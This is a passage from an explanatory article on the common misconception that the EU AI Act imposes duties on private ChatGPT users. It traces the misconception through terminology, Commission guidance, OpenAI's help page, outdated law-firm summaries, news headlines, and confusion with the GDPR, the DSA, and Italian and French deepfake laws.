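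Surveys on related questions give limited evidence about where the belief comes from. In a Forsa survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, a German group of technical inspection companies, 72 per cent had never heard of the Act, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. Those people can hardly have a firm view of what it requires, though they may still have a vague idea that the EU now regulates ChatGPT. In the Netherlands, four in ten entrepreneurs were unsure whether the Act applied to their business, according to The Hague Online's *Most Dutch entrepreneurs still unprepared for the European AI Act*. Their doubts are more justified, because three in ten already used tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and may well be deployers under the Act. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) examines whether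 people agree with the Act's risk-based approach, not what they believe the Act covers.

The best evidence of a misunderstanding concerns online shops. In *KI-Kennzeichnung im Online-Shop*, the Bavarian retail association Handelsverband Bayern rejects a "widespread assumption" that online retailers must label all their AI-generated content. Private users may have similar worries. On 30 July 2026, the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung introduced an article on the labelling rules by asking whether they also affected private users, so its editors presumably expected readers to have that question.

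### "Users" and "use"

The Commission's 2021 proposal called deployers "users" and required them to disclose that a deepfake was artificial. In everyday language, anyone who opens ChatGPT is a user, and readers had to check the proposal's definition to learn that it excluded private use. The European Parliament replaced the word with "deployer" in its June 2023 negotiating position, and the final Act kept the change.

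"Deployer" is less misleading than "user", but hardly anyone outside the field knows the word, so journalists tend to change it back to "user". The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* begins with the labelling of content by "providers and users" and explains "deployers" only afterwards. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* also has "providers and users of certain AI systems" disclosing AI interactions. This isn't exactly wrong, since deployers are users, but the word also covers people who aren't deployers. The Dutch version of the Act has a similar problem, because its term for a deployer, *gebruiksverantwoordelijke* (roughly "the one responsible for the use"), could describe anyone using an AI system.

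The final Act also still refers to "use" in provisions that don't mention the exclusion. Article 1 sets rules for "the use of AI systems in the Union". The December 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes, which Jarovsky quotes in full, covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain systems. Someone who reads only the ban will conclude that it applies to every user, because the exclusion is set out in Articles 2 and 3.

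The European Commission made the same mistake easy in its general FAQ. In a version from April 2026, it wrote that the Act applies to "both public and private actors" who supply an AI system or "use it in the EU". "Private actors" here means businesses, but someone using ChatGPT at home could reasonably think it includes them. The next paragraph lists exemptions for research and military purposes but leaves out personal use. In August, the Commission announced that deepfakes "have to be labelled", without saying by whom. In its press release of 20 July, it had referred more precisely to "providers and deployers", but that only helps readers who know what a deployer is.

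### Advice for customers and employers

OpenAI may have given some private users the impression that they have duties under the Act, even if they use ChatGPT only for recipes. On its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, the company expects its customers in the EU, including "individual users", to avoid activities that are illegal under the Act. It lists eight banned practices and refers to "your own obligations under the EU AI Act".

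The page doesn't go that far. OpenAI asks customers to follow "applicable" legal requirements, and an individual user can be a deployer, for example when working as a freelancer. It also tells customers that its usage policies and other terms prohibit the listed practices. Those terms are contractual, so a private user who collected faces from the internet for a recognition database could break them even if the Act's ban didn't apply to that user. OpenAI might close the account, but it can't impose a fine under the Act.

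The page dates from about mid-July 2026, so its list lacks the December ban on AI-generated intimate material. The gap is unfortunate because this is probably the banned practice private users are most likely to engage in. OpenAI also refers readers to the Commission's guidance on prohibited practices, which does explain the personal-use exclusion, but few people with a casual question will read that far.

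Articles about staff training can mislead in another way. Many explain the AI literacy rule in Article 4 to ordinary firms. *My company is using ChatGPT*, by mkdev, which sells such training, describes a Commission webinar scheduled for February 2025. The most popular question was whether the rule applied to businesses that only used ChatGPT, and Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, answered "Absolutely".

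The mkdev article's answer was right, and it limits its conclusion to companies using chatbots "for work purposes". But most of the article explains why ChatGPT meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is just as true when someone uses it at home. A reader might infer that anyone using an AI system has duties, when a user has them only if they are also a deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities, so the training duty doesn't apply to private use.

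The article is also out of date on what firms must do. It quotes the original Article 4, which required them to "ensure, to their best extent" that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Next Web's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most* correctly describes the current duty as one to "support" AI literacy. It also reports that only 15 per cent of more than 2,000 people surveyed in Germany had received any AI training, so workplace courses can't have cleared up many misunderstandings about the Act.

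Advice for a profession can sound universal when quoted out of context. *Leitfaden zu den KI-Kennzeichnungspflichten der EU* (Schwelle and Urban, 2026), a guide for photographers, warns that the duty to label deepfakes can affect "all of us". The next sentence limits this to people who create or edit images with AI professionally. "All of us" is reasonable when addressed to photographers, but a screenshot of the first sentence alone would be misleading.

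### Summaries of the May draft

Some sources, following the Commission's draft guidelines at the time, told private users that they would have to label certain posts. In May 2026, heise's *AI Transparency* reported that the duty would apply once someone shared privately created content that "can influence political opinion" on social platforms. The law firm William Fry drew a similar conclusion in *Part 1* (2026), using the draft's mayor example. Both described the draft correctly, but the Commission dropped the mayor example in July.

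Such summaries remain available after the guidance changes, and William Fry's was still online in September 2026. It calls the guidelines a draft at the start but just "the Guidelines" afterwards, so someone who arrives from a search engine and skips to the paragraph on personal use could take it for the current position. It also describes the AI Omnibus as a proposal still under consideration, and the grace period for machine-readable marks as something that might be introduced. A page with either statement is older than the final guidelines.

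The general belief would have been false even under the draft, which did not cover most private uses. Not all law-firm advice from that summer was misleading. On 8 July, before the final version came out, Taylor Wessing (2026) told the car industry that the labelling duties applied "only to professional activities, not to purely personal ones". This summary was safe because it relied on the Act itself rather than the draft.

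### Headlines

News coverage understandably concentrates on OpenAI and its competitors. Euronews' headline *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) is accurate about the rules for model providers, but it doesn't make clear whether anything changes for ChatGPT users. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) is also right about the service, but those rules come from a different law, the Digital Services Act.

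An older explainer shows how an article can discuss ChatGPT at length without answering the private user's question. Hilotin, in *AI law kicks in*, wrote in Gulf News about "strict rules" for general-purpose models "like ChatGPT" when the model providers' duties began in August 2025. Users appear as people who might get safer and more transparent AI, with no word on whether they have duties themselves. (The article also puts OpenAI's possible fine at 7 per cent of revenue, which is the limit for prohibited practices and not for the model rules.)

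Headlines about fines or labels can be more worrying. The headline of Kosmo's *Bis zu 15 Millionen Euro Strafe* mentions a penalty of up to €15 million and an AI notice that is "compulsory with immediate effect", but not who has to provide the notice. The technology site Notebookcheck reassured its readers that nobody would impose such a sum on a channel with a few thousand subscribers. The page data for Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) contain a longer headline ending in "for companies", which would have made the rule's scope clearer to private readers.

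One headline nearly states the misconception outright. On 7 August 2026, more than two weeks after the final guidelines came out, Euronews' *Neue EU-KI-Transparenzregeln gelten auch für Alltagsnutzer, nicht nur für Big Tech* (2026) announced that the new transparency rules also applied to "everyday users". The article appeared in thirteen languages, and the French edition said the rules applied "pour tous" (to everyone). Most readers would probably take "everyday users" to mean people like themselves, because the introduction lists them separately from freelancers. The headline could be defended if the term instead meant ordinary people who use AI for paid work.

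### Other laws about ChatGPT and deepfakes

Some people may have heard correctly about a legal restriction and attached it to the wrong law. The Italian block of ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Private users lost access, but the order was addressed to OpenAI and gave them no duties. It was based on the GDPR, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Garante has since acted against the company behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek too, as *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* mentions. (The GDPR can bind private individuals, but only when their activity falls outside its household exemption.)

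The Digital Services Act is easier to confuse with the AI Act because the Commission applied it to ChatGPT in the same month it began enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional obligations, which include removing illegal content and protecting minors. If it doesn't comply, it could face fines of up to 6 per cent of its global revenue.

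These duties fall on OpenAI and may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers searches, such as a request for the names of candidates in a local election. A conversation with ChatGPT about whom to vote for may fall outside it. The user doesn't have to do anything in either case.

Parts of Italy's own AI law, Law No 132 of 2025, do apply to private life. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI tools such as ChatGPT. The law also made it a crime to harm someone by spreading AI-falsified images, videos or voices of them without their consent, if people could mistake the material for genuine. The offence applies to anyone, with no exception for personal use, and carries one to five years in prison. An Italian who says that "the AI law" restricts private individuals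 could therefore be right if they mean this law rather than the EU AI Act.

Criminal law on sexual deepfakes also applies to private people. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing such material without the depicted person's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise threatening to share it in order to coerce someone. The directive binds member states, which have until June 2027 to adopt national laws that bind individuals. It does not require them to criminalise making a sexual deepfake that is never shown to anyone, though national law may be stricter.

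French law comes closest to the labelling duty that people wrongly attribute to the AI Act. Since 2024, Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code has made it an offence to share AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously AI-generated or the person sharing it says that it is. Sexual deepfakes fall under a separate, stricter offence that applies even if they are labelled. A private individual in France who posts a convincing deepfake of the mayor would therefore be wise to label it, even though the AI Act probably doesn't require a label.
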